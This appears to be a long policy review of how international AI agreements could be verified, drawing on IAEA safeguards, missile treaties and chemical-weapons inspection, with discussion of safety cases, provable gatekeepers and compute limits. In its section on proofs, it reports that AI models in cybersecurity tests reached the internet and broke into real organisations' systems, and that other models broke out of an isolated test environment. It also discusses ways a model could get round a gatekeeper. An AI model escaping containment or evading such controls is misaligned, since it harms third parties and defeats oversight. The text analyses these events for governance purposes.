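If the world model has an error rate of one in ten thousand per step, the guarantee is 99% over 100 steps but only 37% over 10,000. Keeping it at 99% over 10,000 steps would require an error rate of about one in a million. An AI agent that takes thousands of actions a day would need an extremely accurate world model or a proof that it could recover from surprises.

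Critics object that the world is too complex to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any AI system that could carry out elaborate plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But such a model might exist only in the AI system's weights, where no inspector could read it. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model puts these in writing. This second reply is more useful for an agreement, because a suspicious government can then challenge the assumptions one by one.

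### Proving the gate instead of the model

Proving something general about the weights of a large model would be extremely difficult. The "gatekeeper" variant avoids the problem by placing a separate component between the model and the world. The model proposes an action, and the gatekeeper uses the world model to predict its consequences. The gatekeeper lets the action through only if it can establish that the consequences meet the specification. Otherwise it blocks the action or substitutes a safe default. Because the proof covers the gatekeeper, it can hold even if the model behind it is impossible to interpret or hostile.

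Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, building DNA synthesisers (machines that make DNA to order) that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The proof would show that the control software refuses every order containing a listed sequence, whichever model or person placed it. The developer could replace the model without proving anything new about the synthesiser.

The gatekeeper checks only the orders sent through it, and it would pass a dangerous sequence that is missing from its list. If the same model can send email, it could also try to persuade someone to order the DNA from another supplier. Gatekeepers therefore suit systems with a few well-defined outputs, such as industrial machinery. A general assistant acts mostly through text, so its gatekeeper would need a definition of harmful advice, which nobody has managed to write.

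A gatekeeper also gives inspectors physical things to check. They would have to confirm that the gate is the only way out and that the installed software is the version the proof covers. They would also have to inspect the hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the equipment.

### How an agreement based on safety cases would work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) outlines a procedure for an agreement requiring all frontier AI development to follow a safety case. Scher and Thiergart were both researchers at MIRI, which later drafted the strict agreement on chips, but the paper gives their own views.

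The developer first submits a safety case describing how it plans to train, test and control the model. The plans cover the model's design, training data, output filters and intended uses. An international body approves or rejects the case. If it approves, inspectors check that the developer does what the case describes.

A developer might have financial reasons to depart from an approved safety case. The experiments and monitoring cost money, and the approval covers only certain uses. A company approved to use a model for AI research could not also use it to run a pharmaceutical business, even if that would be very profitable.

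Inspectors would check the training by repeating parts of it and comparing the results with the developer's records. They would run safety tests in a protected area of the chip, which could confirm that the tested model was the one in use. They could repeat experiments that the developer cites as evidence, or rely on logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. If the safety case depends on filters, the developer would keep the weights in a few secure data centres, and inspectors would make sure the filters were running there.

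Inspectors must also establish that nobody is developing a frontier model without an approved case. Scher and Thiergart would again have them monitor compute, by locating the chips and verifying that none were being used for a large unapproved training run. If developers no longer needed much compute, inspectors would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews, national intelligence and perhaps the tracking of individual researchers. Scher and Thiergart are unsure how well these methods would work.

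Scher and Thiergart describe the necessary mechanisms as "generally not technologically mature". If states wanted the system quickly, inspectors would need much more access, such as permission to read developers' code. Scher and Thiergart think that, with the right technology, inspectors could probably verify that developers follow their safety cases.

That would not make the safety cases sound. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might depend on international approval of a safety case, but they put the procedure in an appendix because the field did not understand AI safety well enough. Their main analysis uses limits on training compute instead. In its March 2026 *Summary* of the work, MIRI judged that AI capabilities were still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. An inspectorate could therefore be ready to check compliance before anyone knew what evidence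 it should require.

### Approving models, pausing them or certifying countries

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that relies less on proving a model safe. Under this Conditional AI Safety Treaty, developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and management. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that evaluate advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

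The treaty needs a threshold, but Scholefield and colleagues found that earlier proposals for international agreements set thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 training operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The tests that auditors would use are also limited. They cite the UK's institute, which has stated that evaluations cannot currently serve as a "certification" that a system is safe. They also report Luca Righetti's argument that a model that is unable to do something dangerous in a test is probably safe in that respect, but a model that succeeds is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology, for example, may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. The power to pause would therefore sometimes stop a harmless model, and states would have to accept this in advance.

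Institutes would also have to trust each other's results. The most revealing tests need deep access to a model and security clearance, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. Allies may be willing to accept each other's findings, but that would be a lot to ask of the United States and China.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) builds on national control. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, meaning states and their regulatory systems, rather than companies or models. To qualify, a state would have to write international standards into law and show that it could enforce them. In one version, the state's regulator would license models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

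The idea comes largely from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for pilots' licences but does not issue them. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet the organisation's standards and can bar their airlines if they do not. For AI, participating states would refuse products whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and they could stop exporting advanced chips there. A state might have to apply these trade rules to keep its own certificate. Enforcement would continue by default, whereas the IAEA has to persuade its board and the Security Council to act in each case. Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement could break down if a major market left.

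Keeping international inspectors out of the leading companies also protects trade secrets, which Trager and colleagues present as an advantage over the IAEA model. Small states that could not afford a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies directly. The most advanced models, however, would probably be examined only by officials from the developer's own country. Trager and colleagues quote an objection to this from Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his inspectors to those of a lift company. He said that a notice that the building's owner had inspected the lift might not be as credible.

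### Safety and safeguards in the nuclear world

IAEA safeguards are designed to detect the diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use, and they do not establish whether a state's reactors are safe. Three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down in March 2011 while under safeguards, although nobody suspected Japan of diverting their fuel. A plant with an excellent safety record could also be supplying a weapons programme. A certificate for an AI model would be about safety, so safeguards are the wrong part of the IAEA's work for states to copy if they want to know whether a model is dangerous.

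The IAEA also works on nuclear safety, but with much less authority. It publishes standards as guidance and visits plants to assess their safety culture, while national regulators decide whether a plant may operate. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* sets out the first of the IAEA's fundamental safety principles, which places the prime responsibility for safety on the people and organisations whose activities create the radiation risk. Regulation also differs between countries, as the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States noted even as they agreed joint principles for using AI in nuclear plants (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). Seokki Cha compared these nuclear safety arrangements with AI in a 2024 article.

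Each state still regulates the safety of its own nuclear plants, even though accidents cross borders. After fallout from Chernobyl spread across Europe in 1986, governments agreed to report to one another on plant safety but did not give an international body the power to license reactors. An international authority that could reject a model's safety case would therefore have a power over AI that the IAEA has never had over nuclear plants.

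Inspectors with the same measurements will calculate the same MUF, but regulators with the same safety case may still disagree, because they have to predict how a system will behave in new situations and judge how much risk is acceptable. One government might tolerate a one-in-a-million annual chance of disaster, while another insists on one in ten million. In the nuclear industry, each country decides for itself how much risk to accept. The strongest reason to treat AI differently is that a model can be used almost anywhere once it is online, so people in other countries bear the risk without having had a say.

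### What a proof can settle between rivals

A proof can make some of this less dependent on regulators. If one state produces a formal proof, another can run it through its own checking program without trusting whoever wrote it. With a test report, the second state has to trust that the developer ran the tests honestly and on the right model. Dalrymple and colleagues compare a proof to a needle in a haystack, hard to find but easy to recognise. A checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code, so each government could have its own experts examine every line.

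Until recently, the work needed to produce proofs was a serious objection to requiring them. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that strong guarantees, even for simple properties of software, took a great deal of highly specialised work, and they hoped that AI could do most of it. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that had been out of reach for decades, and computers checked many of the proofs line by line. Proofs are quickly becoming easy to find, at least when the statement to be proved is precise.

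Mathematicians had already stated those problems precisely, but according to *Solutions for frontier AI safety*, no standards body or international organisation has yet provided a shared formal definition of AI safety. If proofs become easy to produce before governments agree on specifications, a state could present a valid proof of a property that leaves out whatever its rivals fear most. Simple measures that stand in for safety are also risky, because a capable system may satisfy them while defeating their purpose.

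Assumptions about the world can fail even when the specification is clear. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of cybersecurity tests of its Claude models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the models had reached the internet in three cases and broken into the real systems of three organisations. In its September report on the incidents, Anthropic explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), the fault lay in a third party's test environment, and the models had deliberately been run without their usual safeguards against hacking.

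A safety case for those tests could have argued that a model with no connection to outside systems cannot break into them. That argument is valid, and a proof checker would have accepted it, but the model did have a connection. Another government could not have discovered this by rechecking the proof. An inspector who tried to open an outside web page from the test environment might have found the problem in minutes. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they walk through a plant to confirm that it matches its design information. Certification would need such inspections however good the proofs became.

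One visit at the start would not be enough, because a model's actions can make an assumption false that was true at first. Nine days before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI had revealed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for changing conditions in their example of a self-driving car, where monitors check the assumptions during the journey and a backup system takes over if the assumptions stop holding.

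Searching the records afterwards can help, but it can miss incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's automated search of 141,000 transcripts overlooked a fourth break-in, which the company disclosed in September. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. It also agreed to an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

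### What safety engineers think is missing

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), by safety engineers at the University of York and a legal colleague, criticises how AI researchers use safety cases. It points out that in established industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until the system is retired. Safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on release and rest largely on tests having found no serious problem. The paper notes that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not simply because it did not crash during tests.

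They also find mistakes in the arguments. One published template uses test evidence to directly support the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why that evidence is sufficient. The danger is "paper safety", safety engineers' term for a case that becomes a bureaucratic exercise to confirm a decision already made. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the older criticism that safety cases can give false assurance, and add that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

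Feakins and colleagues want to keep safety cases but improve them. Developers would identify hazards early and record what they did about each one at every stage. If the hazard was that a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, they might remove some dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse requests and add further protections before release. They would then record the remaining risk and who had accepted it. Recording who accepted the risk would be awkward in an international agreement, because the company would be accepting it on behalf of people in other countries.

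If this criticism is right, an international body that first saw a safety case shortly before release could do little more than approve it. Scher and Thiergart's procedure partly addresses this objection because the developer submits its plans before training. Similarly, states have to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear plant long before any material arrives. But outsiders would be involved in a company's most sensitive decisions for months, whereas the audits in a simpler scheme might take weeks.

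Feakins and colleagues are also sceptical of formal proof. Engineers have long doubted that formal methods are practical even for modest software, and large neural networks with general abilities are far more complex. This objection is strong for proofs about a model's weights but weaker for proofs about a gatekeeper, whose software can be small, and the progress of 2026 has made the proofs less of an obstacle. The first proofs that a rival government would accept are therefore likely to be about narrow devices. Besides the DNA synthesiser, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI chips that provably work only in an agreed location or that a remote operator can shut down. Such chips would also make the chip accounts easier to enforce.

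## The case against using nuclear safeguards as the model

Many who advise against an IAEA for AI know nuclear policy well. In 2023 the think tank CIRSD noted that AI ethicists and industry figures such as OpenAI's Sam Altman were promoting the idea, while nuclear experts argued against it. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, has since also expressed doubts.

In July 2026 Grossi told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. According to РИА Новости's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), he thinks algorithms are so complex that nobody could group Russia, China and the United States together and claim to be managing them. He would prefer to set some common criteria and work directly with the leading companies, as the IAEA does with the Russian nuclear corporation Rosatom,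 to secure certain minimum guarantees. Grossi had reason to be cautious, because he was also running for UN Secretary-General and any of those three countries could veto him. But he had made a similar point in April, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidates Series*. He said international agencies work well when states have agreed on a clear objective, as they have for aviation, shipping and telecommunications, but called AI "a bigger debate than that".

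In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, calls an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely and verification technically almost impossible. He says states may keep their most advanced work secret. AI also has a huge number of users, spreads fast, often has both civilian and military uses, and can be built into many other systems.

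Kozyulin was responding to calls for a comprehensive ban, and some of his reasons apply less to a narrower agreement. The number of users matters if inspectors have to watch how people use AI, but much less if they only examine a few developers' systems before release. The IAEA also stops tracking nuclear material once it is too dilute to matter. His objections about secrecy and rapid spread are harder to answer.

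Other critics share his concern about the spread of AI. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis argued for Chatham House in 2023 that a nuclear bomb needs special materials that leave measurable traces, whereas AI is mostly software and hard to contain, especially when developers publish it openly. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers, add that AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium, since even tight export controls have not stopped smugglers from taking Nvidia's best chips to China. If they are right, inspectors would have little to count or track.

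### Whether states agree on the danger

States built the nuclear safeguards system because they feared nuclear war and had seen what one bomb did to Hiroshima. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argues that governments will act together only once they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible. Stewart wrote that nobody had yet established a credible path from AI to global catastrophe. Afina and Lewis likewise saw no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk, and worried that talk of one was distracting from harm AI was already doing to ethnic minorities and other vulnerable groups.

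According to Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, Stewart advises identifying specific pathways to disaster before devising controls. IAEA analysts plan each year's inspections around the plausible routes to a bomb, and an AI inspectorate that had not identified comparable routes would not know what to look for.

The evidence has changed since 2023. In 2026, AI models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests. This demonstrated a route to serious harm that an inspector could test for, although it did not threaten humanity. An agreement could start with the few dangers this specific, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, and add others later. Nuclear safeguards also grew in response to events, for example after Iraq. But governments still disagree about how serious the danger from AI is, so Stewart's point about consensus stands.

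### Peaceful and forbidden uses

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think that the clear distinction between civilian and military nuclear programmes makes non-proliferation much easier. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from its spent fuel. The United States therefore has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. AI has no similar separation between peaceful and harmful uses. A system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and one that writes marketing emails can also write disinformation.

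This objection applies to inspection itself. If the permitted and forbidden systems are the same, even a thorough inspection cannot show whether the owner is breaking the rules.

The nuclear line is less clean than Klyman and Piliero suggest, however. They describe plutonium extraction as having no peaceful purpose, but Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to do exactly that for civilian fuel. Enrichment is also dual-use, and most of the effort comes at the start. By the standard measure, called separative work, a plant that has enriched natural uranium to 5% for power stations has already done nearly 80% of the work needed to reach 90%, a typical level for weapons. At 20% it has done about 92%, and at 60% about 98%. (These figures assume that the plant's waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235.)

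Iran's stockpile shows how blurred the line can become. Grossi told the Council on Foreign Relations that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the summer 2025 war began, enough for roughly a dozen warheads. That stockpile contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Grossi also said that Iran did not have a bomb. Enrichment is a continuum, and states have set a threshold at 20%, above which uranium counts as highly enriched and stricter rules apply.

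An AI agreement could likewise choose its own line between permitted and restricted systems. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes the researcher Hickey's argument that states should make the two kinds of system technically easier to tell apart. The argument draws on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their medium-range missiles. A developer might, for instance, sell a general model trained without detailed virology and keep a fuller version for licensed laboratories. Keeping the two versions distinct would be difficult because, as Klyman and Piliero point out, anyone who can retrain a model on dangerous material can cheaply remove its protections.

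States could set a workable limit for AI, but it would restrict more legitimate uses than the limit on uranium enrichment does. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to 5% or less, so a limit of 20% hardly affects the electricity industry. A limit on the information about toxic chemicals that AI models may contain would make the models less useful to chemists who develop medicines.

### A threshold or a slope

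A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old, crude weapon changes how other countries treat its owner. Horowitz and Kahn contrast this with AI, whose strategic value rises gradually with performance, as the value of engines or electricity did. An agreement to stop more countries from getting the bomb has an obvious event to prevent, but an AI agreement has no equivalent, because a slightly better model gives its owner a slightly larger advantage.

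Klyman and Piliero add that the advantages of AI do not level off. By contrast, once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after being attacked, extra warheads added little, so both could accept limits. A government that expects every improvement in AI to bring further gains has much less reason to stop.

Negotiators have nevertheless set limits on things that vary by degree. The INF Treaty covered ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. A missile that flies 490 km is almost as useful as one that flies 510 km, but the rule was clear enough for inspectors to enforce. Governments also sometimes act before a country crosses the nuclear threshold. Horowitz and Kahn cite the American and Israeli strikes on the Iranian plants at Natanz and Fordow to show how much a first bomb matters, but Iran did not yet have a bomb when those plants were struck.

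Once an agreement sets a line, inspectors can work out how quickly they would have to detect a violation, much as the IAEA does from conversion times. Suppose that the limit is 10^25 training operations, the highest among the earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compared. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations per second and might achieve 40% of that in practice. The time that 10,000 of them would need is

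10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Monthly inspections would be just about frequent enough. With 100,000 chips the time falls to three days, and inspectors would need continuous monitoring.

Inspection is still possible without a natural threshold, but a compute limit would be harder to defend over time. 8 kg of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2050 as it is now, while better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. States would have to revise the limit regularly, and each time they would argue again about who gains from it.

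Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might be an exception, because it could give its creator a lasting lead and so have the all-or-nothing value of a first nuclear bomb, though they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven. OpenAI's 2023 proposal and the MIRI draft are both about superintelligence, so this objection is weaker against them than against a plan to certify every advanced model.

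### Companies in the lead

Governments developed nuclear technology and controlled it from the beginning, whereas private companies lead AI development. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. They argue that even a strict government lacks a monopoly on the chips, talent and knowledge, and that record investment gives companies a strong incentive to look for loopholes.

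But safeguards already apply to private companies. A state that accepts inspections uses its own laws to make plant operators cooperate. The IAEA inspects the Rokkasho plant, for example, even though a private company, Japan Nuclear Fuel, owns it. Klyman and Piliero themselves mention another precedent, the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space.

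The minimum guarantees from companies that Grossi suggests would be faster to secure than a treaty, since there are few leading developers and some already admit outside testers. But Rosatom is an awkward example, because the Russian state owns it and decides which of its facilities to offer for inspection. A private developer could withdraw similar guarantees when a competitor moved ahead, unless its government had made them binding.

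A more important difference is who might cheat. IAEA inspectors mainly suspect the state, and a company that runs a power station earns nothing by diverting its plutonium. An AI company could make a lot of money by training a larger model than the agreement allows, perhaps without its government's knowledge. It might also employ researchers in one country, rent chips in another and sell the model worldwide. An AI agreement would therefore need national regulators to monitor the companies, international inspectors to monitor the regulators, and rules for deciding which country is responsible for each model. The treaty's drafters would have to address these problems, but they don't make data centres any harder to inspect.

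### What states would get in return

The NPT is an unequal bargain. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate disarmament. Every other party agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and in return received a right to civilian nuclear technology.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was possible partly because both superpowers wanted to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara expected that eight more states, including Sweden, Australia and Japan, might have them by 1973. Washington and Moscow formed a tacit partnership to prevent this, and serious negotiations began in 1965. The Soviet Union had rejected an earlier American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of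 all dangerous nuclear work. Hatz reports that, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the NPT became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. Boudreaux and colleagues consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would be.

No such idea was visible at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. President Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. President Macron of France wanted more oversight, but also wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models. The NPT let France keep its nuclear weapons, but France might be among the countries that had to give something up under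 an AI agreement built the same way.

Researchers have proposed substitutes for the nuclear bargain. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", under which participating states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and together restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to states that did not join. Another proposal, "NPT+", would combine limits on the spread of advanced AI with rules on its use and a share of the benefits. Both depend on a group of leading states having something that others need. Horowitz and Kahn see this as the weak point. They argue that the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel, and that a cartel fails once outsiders can make the product themselves. They expect China to catch up in chipmaking eventually, and think export controls can only delay this.

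The bargain behind the NPT would also be hard to repeat for AI. Most countries that joined the treaty had no nuclear weapons, and in return for forgoing them they gained access to nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and research. With AI, countries would be giving up largely the same technology they want in return. Leading states could offer the use of certified models over the internet without handing over the weights, much as the United States supplies reactor fuel to partners that agree not to enrich. Countries would then depend on a foreign supplier, which is what Macron wants to avoid.

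An agreement that held every developer to the same safety standard might be easier to justify, because it would not divide the world into states that may have advanced AI and states that may not. But the United States and China would then have to accept the most inspections, the reverse of their position under IAEA safeguards. The INF Treaty is a better precedent for this than the NPT, because the United States and the Soviet Union each admitted the other's inspectors. The lack of a bargain is the most serious objection to a treaty, but it is only a weak objection to the inspection methods, which two rivals could use in their own agreement.

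### What the critics would do instead

Critics of the nuclear template still want rules for AI. Afina and Lewis suggest a model like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with audits, risk assessments and staged release. They would add an international body that collects evidence, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or one that revises its rules at regular conferences, like the International Telecommunication Union. Horowitz and Kahn also favour the FDA and the telecommunication union, along with the International Civil Aviation Organization. The FDA approves each new drug on evidence that the manufacturer supplies, which is much closer to certifying AI models by safety case than the IAEA's safeguards are. The critics' preferred model therefore supports much of what certification would involve.

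Klyman and Piliero doubt that anyone can contain the technology, so they would concentrate on how states behave. They want a promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations, similar to the 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi that their countries would not use cyberattacks to steal intellectual property. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking that promise. Klyman and Piliero also point to the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which requires each side to warn the other of dangerous naval manoeuvres. States could give similar notice of large training runs. But a government cannot see a training run in another country's data centre the way a navy can usually see a ship that comes too close, so it would still need inspectors or another reliable source of information to discover an unannounced run.

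## The case for borrowing separate safeguards tools

Governments could give up on an "IAEA for AI" and still copy some of the IAEA's methods. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes no side on whether the world needs such an agency. Krawec notes that critics usually object to the organisation as a whole, because the technology, the means of enforcement or the role of states would differ. Those objections need not rule out a database of news reports, since it doesn't measure radioactivity or require a treaty.

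Krawec listed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, looked for an AI counterpart to each, both for model development and for compute, and rated the counterparts on four kinds of feasibility. Technical feasibility depends on how complicated the tool would be to build, and institutional feasibility on whether one actor could build it alone or several governments would have to cooperate. Political feasibility depends on who would be willing and able to adopt it, and temporal feasibility on whether adoption would take about a year or much longer. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and a high rating means that somebody could set the tool up soon but doesn't indicate whether it would detect cheating.

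### Comparing three streams of information

The IAEA has three kinds of information about a state: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including published information and tips from other governments. Analysts compare them roughly once a year and look for contradictions. Krawec considers this cross-checking the reason the system works. Inspectors can confirm that all declared nuclear material is in place and still miss material that was never declared, so the agency needs outside information to judge whether a declaration is complete.

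In Egypt, for example, agency staff read papers by current and former Egyptian nuclear officials that pointed to undeclared work, according to the Arms Control Association's article *IAEA*. They raised the matter in September 2004, then inspected Egypt's facilities several times and took environmental samples. Egypt turned out to have left 67 kg of imported uranium tetrafluoride out of its initial declaration in 1982 and to have carried out 16 undeclared experiments in irradiating natural uranium between 1990 and 2003. The agency found no sign of a weapons programme.

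The published papers supplied the lead, but inspectors had to establish what Egypt had done, and they arrived 22 years after the faulty declaration. The follow-up was also weak. Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, complained in *The IAEA Reports on Egypt* (2009) that the agency had been slow to tell its board about contradictions analysts had found, including further unreported material and particles of highly enriched uranium whose source it had not identified. Goldschmidt saw no ground for concluding that Egypt had deliberately evaded its obligations.

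The same comparison would work for data centres. If a developer declares 20,000 H100 chips at a site, the site should draw about 20 megawatts. If the power company's records show 60 megawatts, either the site has a lot of other equipment or the developer has left out about 40,000 chips, and an inspector could find out which.

### From a public database to a compulsory inventory

Krawec considers the IAEA's Open Source Information System the most promising tool to borrow. The software searches the web for keywords related to the nuclear fuel cycle and collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. It tags each item by country and facility, and an AI model ranks the items by likely relevance. Each analyst then confirms or discards the items for their assigned countries, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day.

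An AI version could collect model releases, patents, research papers and data on hardware shipments. Krawec rates it highly feasible because independent researchers could build and publish it without permission from any state or company. Krawec accepts that coverage would be incomplete, and some of the material might also be false. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, warns of AI-generated misinformation and doctored satellite images.

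A more basic limit is that the database would mostly catch people who are not hiding. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks the IAEA's practice of monitoring scientific literature would transfer cleanly to AI, but expects it to work against rule-breakers who publish their results, perhaps for ideological reasons. A lack of publications can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and guessed why. It would be harder to draw that inference about AI companies, because they already keep much of their best work secret.

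Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Under an IAEA scheme, states can share more than their agreements require, such as shipping routes or trade in uranium ore concentrate, and can report monthly or quarterly where the rules require only a yearly report. AI developers already publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Krawec proposes that they add incidents, known misuse, outside audits and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Companies might agree in order to avoid stricter laws.

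But nuclear states volunteer information in addition to the reports they must make, and an AI scheme might have no required reports. Even a willing developer can report too little, as Anthropic did when its first search missed one of its models' break-ins. No outsider had a compulsory record to check Anthropic's count against.

Krawec's third case is the physical inventory listing, the itemised list of nuclear material that a state must submit for each plant. The AI counterpart would be a confidential list of a data centre's chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates it low because it needs a central authority that can compel companies to report, although the list would be simple to compile.

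That rating may be too pessimistic for exported chips, because a government that licenses exports already has some power to compel. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses on-site visits, video inspections and short-notice requests for buyers to return randomly chosen chips. It treats export controls as a testing ground for methods a later international agreement could use. An exporting country could make a hardware inventory a condition of the licence. Such a rule would miss chips that never cross a border, including many in American data centres and those that China makes for itself.

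### What missile and chemical inspectors can do

Other inspection systems have tools that the IAEA lacks. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari wrote *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* for an online research event in April 2026. The paper uses a database at Uppsala University to analyse 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. It sorts the mechanisms by who inspects: the parties, a body created by the treaty, or an existing body. It then compares bilateral treaties with multilateral ones.

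*Who Watches?*, a second study of the same data by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, finds that the parties to bilateral treaties inspect each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In multilateral treaties, institutions carry out 47% of mechanisms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate. The data only cover what treaties provide for, so they don't show whether inspectors ever caught anyone.

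The missile treaties let great powers inspect each other on equal terms. Under the INF Treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched what left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory kept making a permitted missile throughout, so the inspectors had to tell allowed products from banned ones. The IAEA has no comparable access in the United States or Russia, where it can choose facilities to inspect only from a list the government provides.

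These treaties also protected spying. Belfield recounts that Soviet leaders refused on-site inspection in the early 1970s, so the first agreements relied on satellites, seismographs and other intelligence that each side gathered for itself. The parties promised not to interfere with this monitoring. All ten such promises in the Uppsala data are in bilateral treaties, as are all seven bans on concealment. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has a similar clause. A ban on concealment could forbid states to disguise the data centre cooling equipment that analysts look for in satellite images.

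*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, including the depth of access, the independence of inspectors and whether inspections happen automatically. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, came first with 59. Two other missile treaties, its successor New START and the INF Treaty, scored 57 and 54, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. The team chose the weights, so small differences in score mean little. The paper attributes the high scores to rivals having an equal interest in checking each other, and finds verification weaker in multilateral treaties. But the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran scored 49 with the IAEA as its inspector, which suggests that an international agency can have deep access if the parties grant it.

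Reciprocal inspection ends when the rivals stop wanting it. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) points out that the INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 and New START expired in February 2026 without a successor.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a multilateral alternative. It holds every member to the same ban, whereas the NPT exempts five states. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants and have an explicit right to interview staff. It sorts chemicals into schedules by risk, with different rules for each, as an AI agreement might do with classes of model. Any member can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, whereas an IAEA special inspection at an undeclared site needs the state's agreement.

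No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute to governments' reluctance to accuse a country with a powerful patron. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger inspections automatically. Their proposed organisation would deal with industry much as the chemical weapons inspectorate does, and its technology would draw on that of the body that monitors for nuclear tests through a network of 337 facilities. It would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would also investigate anomalies, respond to requests from states and make routine visits to the most important sites.

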